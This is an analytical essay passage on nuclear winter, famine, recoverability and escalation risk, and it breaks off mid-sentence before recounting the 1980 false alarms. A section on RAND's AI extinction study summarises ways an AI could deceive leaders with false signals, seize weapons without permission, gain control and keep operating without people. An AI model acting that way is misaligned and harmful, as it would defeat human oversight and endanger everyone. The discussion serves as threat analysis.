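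Coupe and colleagues (2019) returned to a war between the United States and Russia. They put 150 Tg of soot into two climate models to see whether the result depended on the model. In both, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The simulations started with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so they did not test whether fires would lift it that far. Mills and colleagues did much the same with their 5 Tg. All these results therefore depend on a separate estimate of how much soot would reach that height.

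### Calculating the soot

That estimate is a product of five terms:

soot aloft = burned area × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

For the war between India and Pakistan, Toon and colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, so 100 bombs would burn 1,300 square kilometres. Their fuel loads for the 50 leading urban targets in the two countries ranged from 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre. At 300 kilograms per square metre, the burned area would contain 390 million tonnes of fuel. They also assumed that rain would remove 20% of the soot as it rose.

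To reach the published total of 5 Tg with these figures, the other two terms must multiply to about 1.6%. The calculation below uses 80% for the share of fuel that burns and 2% for the soot it gives off. These are illustrative values, chosen to match the total:

390 million tonnes × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 5 million tonnes, or 5 Tg

The 5 Tg is the amount of soot that remains after the first rain and starts to rise, and somewhat less reaches the stratosphere. Mills and colleagues placed the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres, which is still below the stratosphere in South Asia. In their model, sunlight then lifted 60 to 70% of it into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

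A team at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, got a very different result for the same war, with no nuclear winter and only small effects on global temperature, which lasted at most five years. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball and the fire instead of assuming how high the smoke would go. Because of where they work, they were reluctant to model an attack on a foreign city, so they used data from a suburb of Atlanta with roughly 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the total in the earlier work, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres. In their climate simulation, rain removed 78% of the soot below 9 kilometres within two months.

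The team later published figures in which about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. Putting the lower fuel load and this lower share into the worked example shows how much each matters.

| Fuel per square metre | Share of soot lofted | Soot aloft |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 80% | 5 Tg |
| 10 kg | 80% | 0.17 Tg |
| 300 kg | 6% | 0.37 Tg |
| 10 kg | 6% | 0.01 Tg |

Either change alone brings the soot below 0.4 Tg, too little for a nuclear winter. The Los Alamos team's own figure was about 0.2 Tg, well above the last row, largely because they counted all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot. They later said this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. The two studies' similar soot totals are therefore partly a coincidence, since one team assumed much more fuel and the other assumed much more soot per unit of fuel.

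The two groups disagree about the fires but agree about how soot would affect the climate. When Reisner and colleagues put 5 Tg of soot at the height the others had assumed, they found similar effects on temperature and rainfall.

### The argument over the fires

Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos simulation had not produced a firestorm and could not have with so little fuel. They calculated a fuel load of only 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion, and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. Both figures are far below the firestorm threshold of 40 and less than a tenth of the load in any of the 100 Indian and Pakistani urban areas in the earlier studies.

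The critics also thought that the surface winds in the simulation were too strong. They objected that Reisner and colleagues had assumed a dry, stable atmosphere, which leaves out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud above a large fire. This heat helps smoke to rise. Their last objection was that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire, although the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours.

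*Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) reported new Los Alamos simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel load from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only about doubled the soot. Raising it to 720 multiplied the soot by only about six, apparently because the fire ran short of oxygen. In that run, about 1.5 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, again roughly 6% of the total. This is almost a third of the disputed 5 Tg, although the 1.5 Tg figure includes the overstatement described above.

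The team admitted that they had simulated a conflagration, which is a mass fire without a single rising column, rather than a firestorm. But they argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because many buildings there are concrete, which burns poorly and collapses into rubble that smothers the flames. On the wind, they answered that their surface winds blew at 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm limit of 3.6. They accepted that they had left out the heat from condensation, but pointed out that clouds also produce rain, which might remove more than 20% of the soot. On the fire's length, they expect paper and other light fuels to burn quickly at the start and carry most of the soot upwards. They expect furniture and other heavy fuels to burn later and send less soot high into the atmosphere.

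The reply is stronger on fuel than on clouds. A simulation without moisture can't show whether condensation would lift more soot than the rain removed. The point about concrete is reasonable, but concrete buildings contain furniture, insulation and cladding that may burn. Hess says researchers still need to survey how much of this material there is. The higher estimate has a similar weakness, because it uses Hiroshima's burned area for every bomb, and most buildings there were wooden. For a war with a hundred small bombs, neither side seems to have shown that the other is wrong.

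Scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, studied the same war with a third set of models, and their results fall between the other two. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated individual smoke plumes and passed the results to a global climate model. They found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. According to ZME Science, they expected a drop of 1 to 1.5 °C in global surface temperature if the bombs hit dense urban areas, and little or no effect if they hit suburbs. The choice of target may therefore explain a good part of the dispute.

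According to Ross, most of the researchers who predict severe effects work at universities and civilian laboratories, while most of the sceptics work at laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. He argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, and that the prospect of nuclear winter weakens the case for striking first, because even a successful attack could ruin the attacker's own harvests. He also says that neither side has been politically neutral. These possible biases are a reason for the two groups to test their models together, which Ross says they do not do, but they are not evidence about how cities built of concrete burn.

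### From soot to famine

The most widely cited estimates of famine are by Xia and colleagues (2022), most of whom belong to the group that predicts severe effects. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, they estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

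The researchers started with six amounts of soot, which they assumed were already in the stratosphere. A climate model calculated how each amount would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight, and other models calculated the effects on four major crops and on sea fish. They then estimated how much food each country would have left in the second year, by which time people would have eaten the stored food. The five smallest cases are wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, with 150 Tg of soot, nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

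| Soot | Weapons and yield | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 × 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 × 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 × 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 × 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 × 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

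The figures in the last column are out of a population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries in the study. The calculation assumes that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain that farmers now feed to livestock. It also assumes that each country gives as many people as it can a ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives everyone else nothing. If people also ate all the food that households now waste, the figure for 150 Tg would fall only to 5.08 billion.

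Trade matters a great deal in the smaller wars. Xia and colleagues calculated that if trade stopped without a war or any change in harvests, countries could feed 94.8% of the world's population, leaving about 350 million people without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, where grain normally fed to livestock makes up for some of the loss. At 5 Tg, the famine therefore seems to come more from the loss of trade than from the cold. Crops produce 7% fewer calories in the models, but if countries shared the food evenly, everyone would have enough to keep up normal physical activity.

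With 47 Tg of soot, crop calories fall by up to half. The world could feed everyone only if people ate all the grain now used as feed, wasted no food and shared it perfectly. With 150 Tg, crop calories fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years after the war, and the average temperature over farmland drops by as much as 14.8 °C. The losses are greatest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Australia would do much better than most countries, mainly because its wheat would suffer less, and New Zealand would also avoid the worst losses.

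The estimates leave out measures that would reduce the famine, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make it worse. Other researchers, who assume that trade continues and that countries adapt quickly on a large scale, conclude that the world could prevent many, possibly all, of these deaths. The deaths in the table are therefore best read as what a given amount of soot would cause if people responded very poorly.

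### Ultraviolet radiation

A nuclear war can also affect distant countries by destroying ozone, which normally absorbs about 90% of UV-B, the part of sunlight that does most to cause sunburn. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets more UV-B through, but the soot also blocks sunlight. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates deaths from skin cancer using existing simulations of the 5 Tg and 150 Tg wars.

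After the smaller war, the loss of ozone raises UV-B at the surface more than the soot lowers it. Average UV-B rises by about 20% in one simulation and by up to 55% in another with newer chemistry. Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the first 10 to 15 years, and between about 21,000 and 75,000 over a century. After the larger war, the soot blocks so much light that UV-B at first falls by about 90%. By the eighth or ninth year, much of the soot has gone but the ozone has not recovered, and UV-B is about 40% above normal. Over the century, the larger war leads to about 15,800 fewer deaths from skin cancer.

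For these estimates, Xu and colleagues assume the population of 2000, no deaths from the war or the famine, and no change in how much time people spend outdoors. They do not claim that skin cancer would be a major cause of death after a nuclear war. Their largest total, 75,000 extra deaths over a century, would raise the normal toll of about 72,000 deaths a year by about 1%. They describe the two figures as comparable, but one covers a century and the other a single year.

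Their results are more useful as evidence of how far the harm spreads, since UV-B rises in both hemispheres after a war between two neighbouring countries. They also show that harm can be worldwide without being very severe. Damage to crops and sea life from the extra radiation could be more serious, but Xu and colleagues did not estimate it. These results, like the famine figures, depend on the soot reaching the stratosphere.

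### What the National Academies concluded

Congress asked for the National Academies' review in 2021, as the dispute between the laboratories continued. The committee examined classified models of the fires and their smoke as well as the open literature, but did no quantitative modelling of its own. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four wars for future researchers to model:

- a large strategic exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers
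- a moderate strategic exchange of 400 warheads
- a regional war with 150 warheads
- a single detonation

All four scenarios are set in the Northern Hemisphere and assume that countries use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would use everything. The committee notes that plausible wars today are far smaller than those in the studies of the 1980s. The 150 Tg case in the famine study uses 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as the committee's largest war and slightly more than the roughly 4,012 that all nuclear states now have deployed.

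The committee found that uncertainty accumulates over the steps from explosion to famine. If each of the five terms in the soot formula could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32 when all the errors point the same way. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a typical error would be closer to a factor of five. The later steps add more uncertainty.

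The National Academies committee considers the climate system relatively well understood, and fires, ecosystems and human decisions much less so. It recommends that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

The committee did not rank the rival estimates of soot, and Ross writes that it largely avoided giving some studies more credibility than others. He adds that most of the literature agrees that large amounts of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet. The committee's caution makes sense, since the fire models have not been tested enough to settle the dispute. But it leaves governments without an official estimate of how likely severe cooling would be in any of the four wars. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the local, regional and planetary effects of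 nuclear war. It will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

### How reach depends on the war

A single detonation, the smallest of the committee's four wars, would not harm the whole world through its climate. Even by the higher estimates, a 100-kiloton weapon on a dense city would produce at most about 0.15 Tg of soot, a small fraction of what the regional war would produce. A war in South Asia with around 100 to 150 warheads would cool the whole planet for more than a decade if Mills and colleagues are right about the fires, but would have a small effect for a few years if Reisner and colleagues are right.

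For larger wars, the targets matter at least as much as the number of weapons. In the famine table, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons produce 37 Tg of soot, but doubling the number adds only 10 Tg, presumably because the densest cities burn first. In the war between the major powers, each 100-kiloton weapon produces less than a quarter as much soot as in the 250-weapon war. By these figures, 400 of these weapons used on the most crowded cities of South Asia could put around 40 Tg into the stratosphere. The same number aimed at missile silos in open country would probably produce far less, since there is much less to burn.

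Even the Los Alamos results do not rule out worldwide effects from a large war. According to Hess, Reisner estimated in 2019 that a significant climate effect would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. That threshold is much higher than the other group would accept, but countries have enough weapons to cross it. An exchange of 2,000 warheads could easily do so if a fair share of them fell on cities.

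Teller treated the uncertainty as a reason to doubt that nuclear winter should influence policy. Taleb and colleagues would draw the opposite conclusion, because their 2014 rule requires near-certainty that an activity is safe, and nobody can be nearly certain that the smoke from a large nuclear war would stay in the troposphere. The Los Alamos study comes closest to evidence of safety, but it covers only 100 small bombs and leaves out clouds. Under the rule, if competent scientists disagree about whether a war would cool the planet, that is enough to treat worldwide harm as a real possibility.

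Ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone gives the famine estimate for 500 weapons only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise expects no famine. The expected number of famine deaths is still about 250 million, more than the 164 million people the explosions would kill directly. A sceptic would have to be very confident that the estimate is wrong to conclude that famine is not the larger part of the expected harm.

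Hess also appeals to a precautionary principle, under which people should assume the worst case when millions of lives are at stake. That is looser than the 2014 version, which requires a risk of ruin. Worldwide harm would be ruin only if humanity could not recover from it. How far the harm spreads also depends on the size of the war. If few enough weapons were used, the harm from their smoke would stay local, but this is useful only if a war that starts small also stays small.

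## Could humanity recover from a nuclear war?

A severe nuclear winter might kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. Whether the precautionary principle applies to nuclear war therefore depends on what kind of permanent loss the principle requires.

### Three thresholds

Extinction is the most demanding threshold. Researchers often count humanity as extinct even if a few people survive, because a tiny group may be unable to sustain itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, which reports on a 2022 tournament, counts a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

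Permanent collapse is less extreme than extinction because people survive, but they never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The review *Extinction of the human species* explains that scholars usually group both outcomes under the term "existential risk".

In a recoverable catastrophe, a large share of humanity dies and the survivors eventually rebuild. The tournament had a related category, in which more than 10% of all people die within five years, whether or not the rest recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, would not have met that threshold.

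The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. The 2014 paper's method of adding up harm over time gives a similar result, because survivors could rebuild after the 99% war.

The 2014 paper's main example of ruin is extinction, but it also applies the term to "a significant segment" of society. These two standards can conflict, as they do for the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which killed 90% of the indigenous population according to one estimate in the review. The loss was permanent for many of those societies, but humanity as a whole kept growing. This probably counts as ruin under the paper's looser wording, though not if ruin means extinction.

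### Where people could survive

The strongest reason to expect survivors is that the cold would be uneven. In a large war, most of the targets and most of the soot would be in the Northern Hemisphere. New Zealand might cool by up to 5 °C in a severe nuclear winter, about a third of the worst average drop over the world's farmland, because the surrounding ocean holds its heat. Some of the tournament's forecasters also pointed to people in places that nobody would bother to attack, such as isolated Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra, though the tundra may be a poor refuge because it is already so cold.

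Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, asked whether New Zealand could feed its 5.1 million people on crops that tolerate frost. They used linear programming, a method for minimising or maximising one quantity while keeping others within limits, to minimise the farmland needed. Each person had to get 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kilocalories) and 81 grams of protein a day, which is what New Zealanders eat now. The mix that needed the least land was about 97% wheat and 3% carrots by area.

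They repeated the calculation for four levels of damage to farming. The 8% and 61% losses come from the famine study's cases with 5 and 150 Tg of soot, and the 28% loss comes from older New Zealand research on a very large war.

| Loss of farm output | Land needed for wheat and carrots | Share of present cropland | Share of energy needs that present frost-resistant crops would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
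| None | 116,000 ha | 19% | 74% |
| 8% | 126,000 ha | 20% | 69% |
| 28% | 161,000 ha | 26% | 54% |
| 61% | 297,000 ha | 48% | 29% |

In the worst case, New Zealand's current crops would leave a food shortfall of 71%. The country has enough land to close this gap, but farmers would have to expand wheat from the 43,500 hectares grown in 2021 to about 287,000. They could also produce other food, since the main pasture grasses survive frost and some tender crops could grow in greenhouses. If these sources provided half of people's food, current frost-resistant crops would provide the other half in every case except the worst.

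Wilson and colleagues assume that all foreign trade stops and ignore food already in storage, which makes their results pessimistic. But they also use normal crop yields, reduced only for the nuclear winter, even though those yields depend on imported diesel, fertiliser and pesticides. They make no allowance for food wasted after it leaves the farm or for damage from extra ultraviolet light.

Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, considered the whole world after a war that produces 150 Tg of soot. Most of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches emergency food supplies. They assumed that the war happens in May, when food stocks in the north are near their lowest, and put together diets of 2,100 kilocalories a day for three periods of three to nine months each:

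- stored grain, fish, and meat from animals that farmers can no longer feed
- potatoes, seaweed, and sugar made from wood and crop waste
- crops from greenhouses and warmer regions, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane

Pham and colleagues compared these diets with recommended nutrient intakes. The diets met most needs but could lead to long-term shortages of vitamins D, E and K, which would not necessarily be life-threatening.

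This is evidence that the foods would make an adequate diet if people could get enough of them, but the study assumes that they could. The timing looks tight, because stocks would run out after three to six months, while seaweed and wood sugar would each take about six months to produce in quantity, greenhouses six months to a year, and bacterial protein about a year. In 2012, the world harvested 3 million tonnes of dried seaweed, or roughly one gram a day for each person now alive. Pham and colleagues say that careful preparation is essential.

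Humanity could avoid extinction with much less than this. Even in the famine study's worst case, where 5.34 billion people run out of food, around a billion would still have some. The two food studies are more relevant to how many people would survive and whether they could keep a modern society going.

### What the survivors would lack

New Zealand is one of the best-placed countries, but it would still have serious trouble. Its food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its people eat, but most of that food is dairy, which needs daily milk collection and large factories. Wilson and colleagues note that farmers also import seed and machinery parts. They add that banks and government departments may keep data on computers in countries the war has destroyed, which could leave the government unable to pay its citizens. They suggest stockpiling paper money or gold coins.

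Places that no bomb hits would lose much of what makes them productive. Survivors might be able to live on simpler farming, but rebuilding industry would be harder. Earlier generations industrialised with coal and oil that were easy to reach, and much of that is gone. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, a collection of interviews from 80,000 Hours, the scientist Lewis Dartnell discusses how people could recover without much coal or oil. Books would survive in many places, but many skills depend on specialists and suppliers who might not.

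Another war might also follow. In the National Academies' scenarios, countries keep about half of their weapons in reserve, so governments facing famine could still have thousands of warheads.

Disasters can also make one another worse. *Extinction of the human species* notes that several past mass extinctions seem to have had more than one cause. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, for example, hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. According to the review, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. A pandemic that rich countries could contain today might be much deadlier for scattered groups of survivors with no vaccine factories.

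On the other hand, humans lived in small groups without industry for most of their history. The review cites an estimate that natural hazards pose an extinction risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that this record is weak evidence of how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The objection is fair, particularly for the first few years, when people who have never farmed would have to learn quickly.

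Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. She deliberately leaves out the chance that survivors would stagnate forever, and describes her work as a first step. Researchers seem to know less about permanent collapse than about any other outcome, perhaps because nobody can model whether people would reinvent technology such as power stations.

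### Estimates of extinction

In answers published in 2012, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on nuclear winter with Alan Robock, put the chance that 150 Tg of soot would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This is the chance if the nuclear winter happens, so it doesn't account for how likely the war is.

Oman based his estimate of the extinction risk on Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Many eruptions of that size must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors, so he reasoned that each one probably carried a low risk. He expected survivors to live mainly on fish and less productive farming, with little or no fuel or fertiliser.

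He thought there was a 20 to 30% chance that the Northern Hemisphere would fare materially worse than it did after Toba, but only about a 1 to 5% chance for the Southern Hemisphere, which he treated as decisive. Together, his figures imply that even if the south fared worse, the chance of extinction would be at most about 1%. He did not explain why it would be so low, and he said he had never made such an estimate before.

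There is now evidence that the Toba eruption did not nearly wipe out humans, as scientists once thought it had, so people may have coped with it better than Oman believed. But Oman also mentioned newer papers in which Toba cooled the climate less than he had assumed. If they are right, the fact that humans survived Toba is weaker evidence that they would survive a nuclear winter.

Much larger arsenals would raise the risk, though Oman expected the damage to grow more slowly than the number of weapons because there is a limited number of cities to burn. One reader, commenting on the online essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, agrees that extinction is unlikely with today's arsenals but argues that a new arms race could make it much more likely. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War and could now afford far more.

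Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated total risk, including the chance that a war happens. They were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts. They worked in teams from June to October, and the organisers paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader compared the results with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's figures are personal judgements and cover permanent collapse as well as extinction.

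| Who | Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century | 0.1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Specialists in each field (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |

In all three rows, the estimated risk from AI is higher than the risk from nuclear weapons. Ord's AI figure is 100 times his nuclear figure, while the tournament's AI figures are only about five times its nuclear figures. Ord's nuclear figure is close to the superforecasters', even though it covers more outcomes.

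Assuming a nuclear war happens, the tournament participants thought extinction was much more likely than Oman did. The superforecasters' median chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, meaning more than 10% of humanity dead, was 4%. Dividing their extinction figure by this suggests that about 2% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The nuclear specialists gave catastrophe an 8% chance, and the same calculation gives about 7%. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these are hundreds or thousands of times higher than Oman's figures, even though Oman was considering a more severe disaster.

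One explanation is that people are bad at judging very small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction about a millionfold, according to a reader's summary of the full report. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected. Also, only 13 nuclear experts answered the question about nuclear extinction. Of all the experts in the tournament, half dropped out and 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction.

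The forecasters disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

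The figures for AI are probably the most dated. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. In a separate survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

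In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a later survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of nuclear catastrophe and nuclear experts gave 5%. These figures are not for extinction, so they can't replace the ones in the table.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try, and they did not estimate a probability.

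They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. These arguments don't depend on who launches the weapons, so they also apply to a war between states. A disaster smaller than the asteroid might still kill everyone, although some scholars think a few human populations would survive even an asteroid of that size.

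The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report on how AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false signals, or it could take control of weapons without permission.

The other two routes looked more dangerous. The team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens, although an attacker would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, which the report calls a true extinction threat, but the team was unsure what AI would contribute. According to Vermeer, AI would need four things to cause extinction by any route: the goal of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep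 operating without people.

The report also considers combined attacks. A pathogen would not need to kill as many people if someone then aimed nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. So the finding that nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction doesn't rule out that they could contribute to it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, thinks RAND used the wrong standard. Its article *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. If AI took control of the world in a similar way, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed.

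Foreign armies drove the occupiers out of the Netherlands five years later, so the example also shows that losing control can be temporary. The group's argument relies on the large assumption that an AI would hold power everywhere and indefinitely. But it identifies an important difference from nuclear war. Soot falls out of the atmosphere whatever the survivors do, whereas an AI that had taken control might actively stop people from recovering.

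Vermeer rejects using a precautionary principle to stop AI development, because people highly value the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Taleb and colleagues would not accept either reason when ruin is possible.

### Which of these losses would be ruin?

If only extinction counts, the case against nuclear weapons is fairly weak. If a 150 Tg war happened once every century, which is a very pessimistic assumption, Oman's higher figure of 1 in 10,000 implies that the total chance of extinction would reach 1% after about 10,000 years. That risk per century is a little below the upper limit for natural hazards, about 1 in 8,700. The tournament's figures imply a considerably greater danger. On a strict reading of the 2014 paper, either risk would be unacceptably high. But that reasoning would also rule out many other things, so it gives no special reason to single out nuclear weapons.

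The case for counting a large nuclear war as ruin is much stronger if ruin includes permanent collapse. People have never tried to rebuild an industrial society after losing most of its trade, fuel and population at once. The survivors in New Zealand might manage it within a few generations, or further wars and epidemics might keep interrupting them. A large nuclear war counts as ruin here because nobody can show that recovery is nearly certain, though there is little direct evidence that it would fail.

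A recoverable catastrophe is not ruin under the paper's definition, even if it kills five billion people. It would count as ruin under the phrase "a significant segment", but so would a severe pandemic or perhaps a long conventional war, and the principle would lose its intended narrow scope. Someone who rejects that broad reading can still think five billion deaths are reason enough to prevent a nuclear war, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support preventing one.

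Permanent collapse is probably the best standard because it involves an irreversible loss but doesn't require everyone to die. Only a large war could plausibly cause it, and a single detonation would fall far short unless others followed.

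## How likely is one detonation to become a large war?

A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city, but the harm would be local. The smoke would have little effect on the climate, and the rest of the world could send help. The harm would spread further only if somebody fired more weapons, so escalation depends on governments and armed forces, and on what they believe is happening.

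### Routes from one weapon to many

Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. If an attack comes anyway, leaders have to decide whether to carry out the threat. They may fear that doing nothing would invite a further attack, but if they retaliate, the attacker then has the same reason to strike again.

Alliances can bring more states into a war. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, two of which, Britain and France, have their own nuclear weapons. A Russian nuclear strike on a Polish airbase would put the American, British and French governments under pressure to respond, though no treaty obliges them to use nuclear weapons.

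A state may also fire because it is afraid of losing its weapons. Missiles in silos can't move, so an enemy who knows where they are can try to destroy them before they launch. Schelling (1980) devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In a simple version, a government believes with probability p that its enemy is about to strike. An enemy first strike would do damage B, while striking first would limit the damage to A. Striking first minimises expected damage if p is greater than A/B. The government would therefore have to think an attack more than 50% likely if striking first would halve the damage, and more than 90% likely if it would prevent only a tenth of it.

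Submarines are hard for an enemy to find and destroy, so they make it safer to wait and keep A close to B. But both governments can do this calculation, and each one's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid, so the probability p can rise on both sides even if neither wants a war.

A government can launch its missiles after its warning systems report an attack but before the attack arrives. The United States added this option to its war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019).

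The time for such a decision is very short. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, but an earlier system for detecting missiles from nearby submarines gave only three to seven minutes. On 3 October 1979, Odom got a call at four in the morning about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon, which turned out to be a false alarm. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he says the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

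Newer weapons may leave even less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut decision time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. This may overstate the change, since satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider, though the glider's target would be harder to predict.

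### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from Soviet satellites. One of these new satellites was watching an American missile base in Montana from about 32,000 kilometres up. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, found that the satellite, the base and the sun were in line that night. Their best guess is that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the hot gas from a rocket. The system first reported one launch, and eventually five.

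Petrov told a reporter that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Within five minutes he had decided the alarm was false. He knew the system had flaws, and he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles.

The alarm came at a time when senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises that autumn, according to Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). An American intelligence board later concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger" during one of these exercises, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). Other documents from the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger to try to stop new American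 missiles from going to Western Europe.

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an overstatement. He had several levels of command above him, and the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If he had confirmed the alarm and his superiors had believed it, they would probably have issued a preliminary order preparing their forces to retaliate.

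The American false alarms of June 1980 had a more ordinary cause. A computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, constantly sent other command centres a message with the number of incoming missiles. The number was normally zero, and the message showed that the line was working. Then a 46-cent chip failed and started replacing some of the zeros with twos. Podvig pieced together the events of 3 June from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

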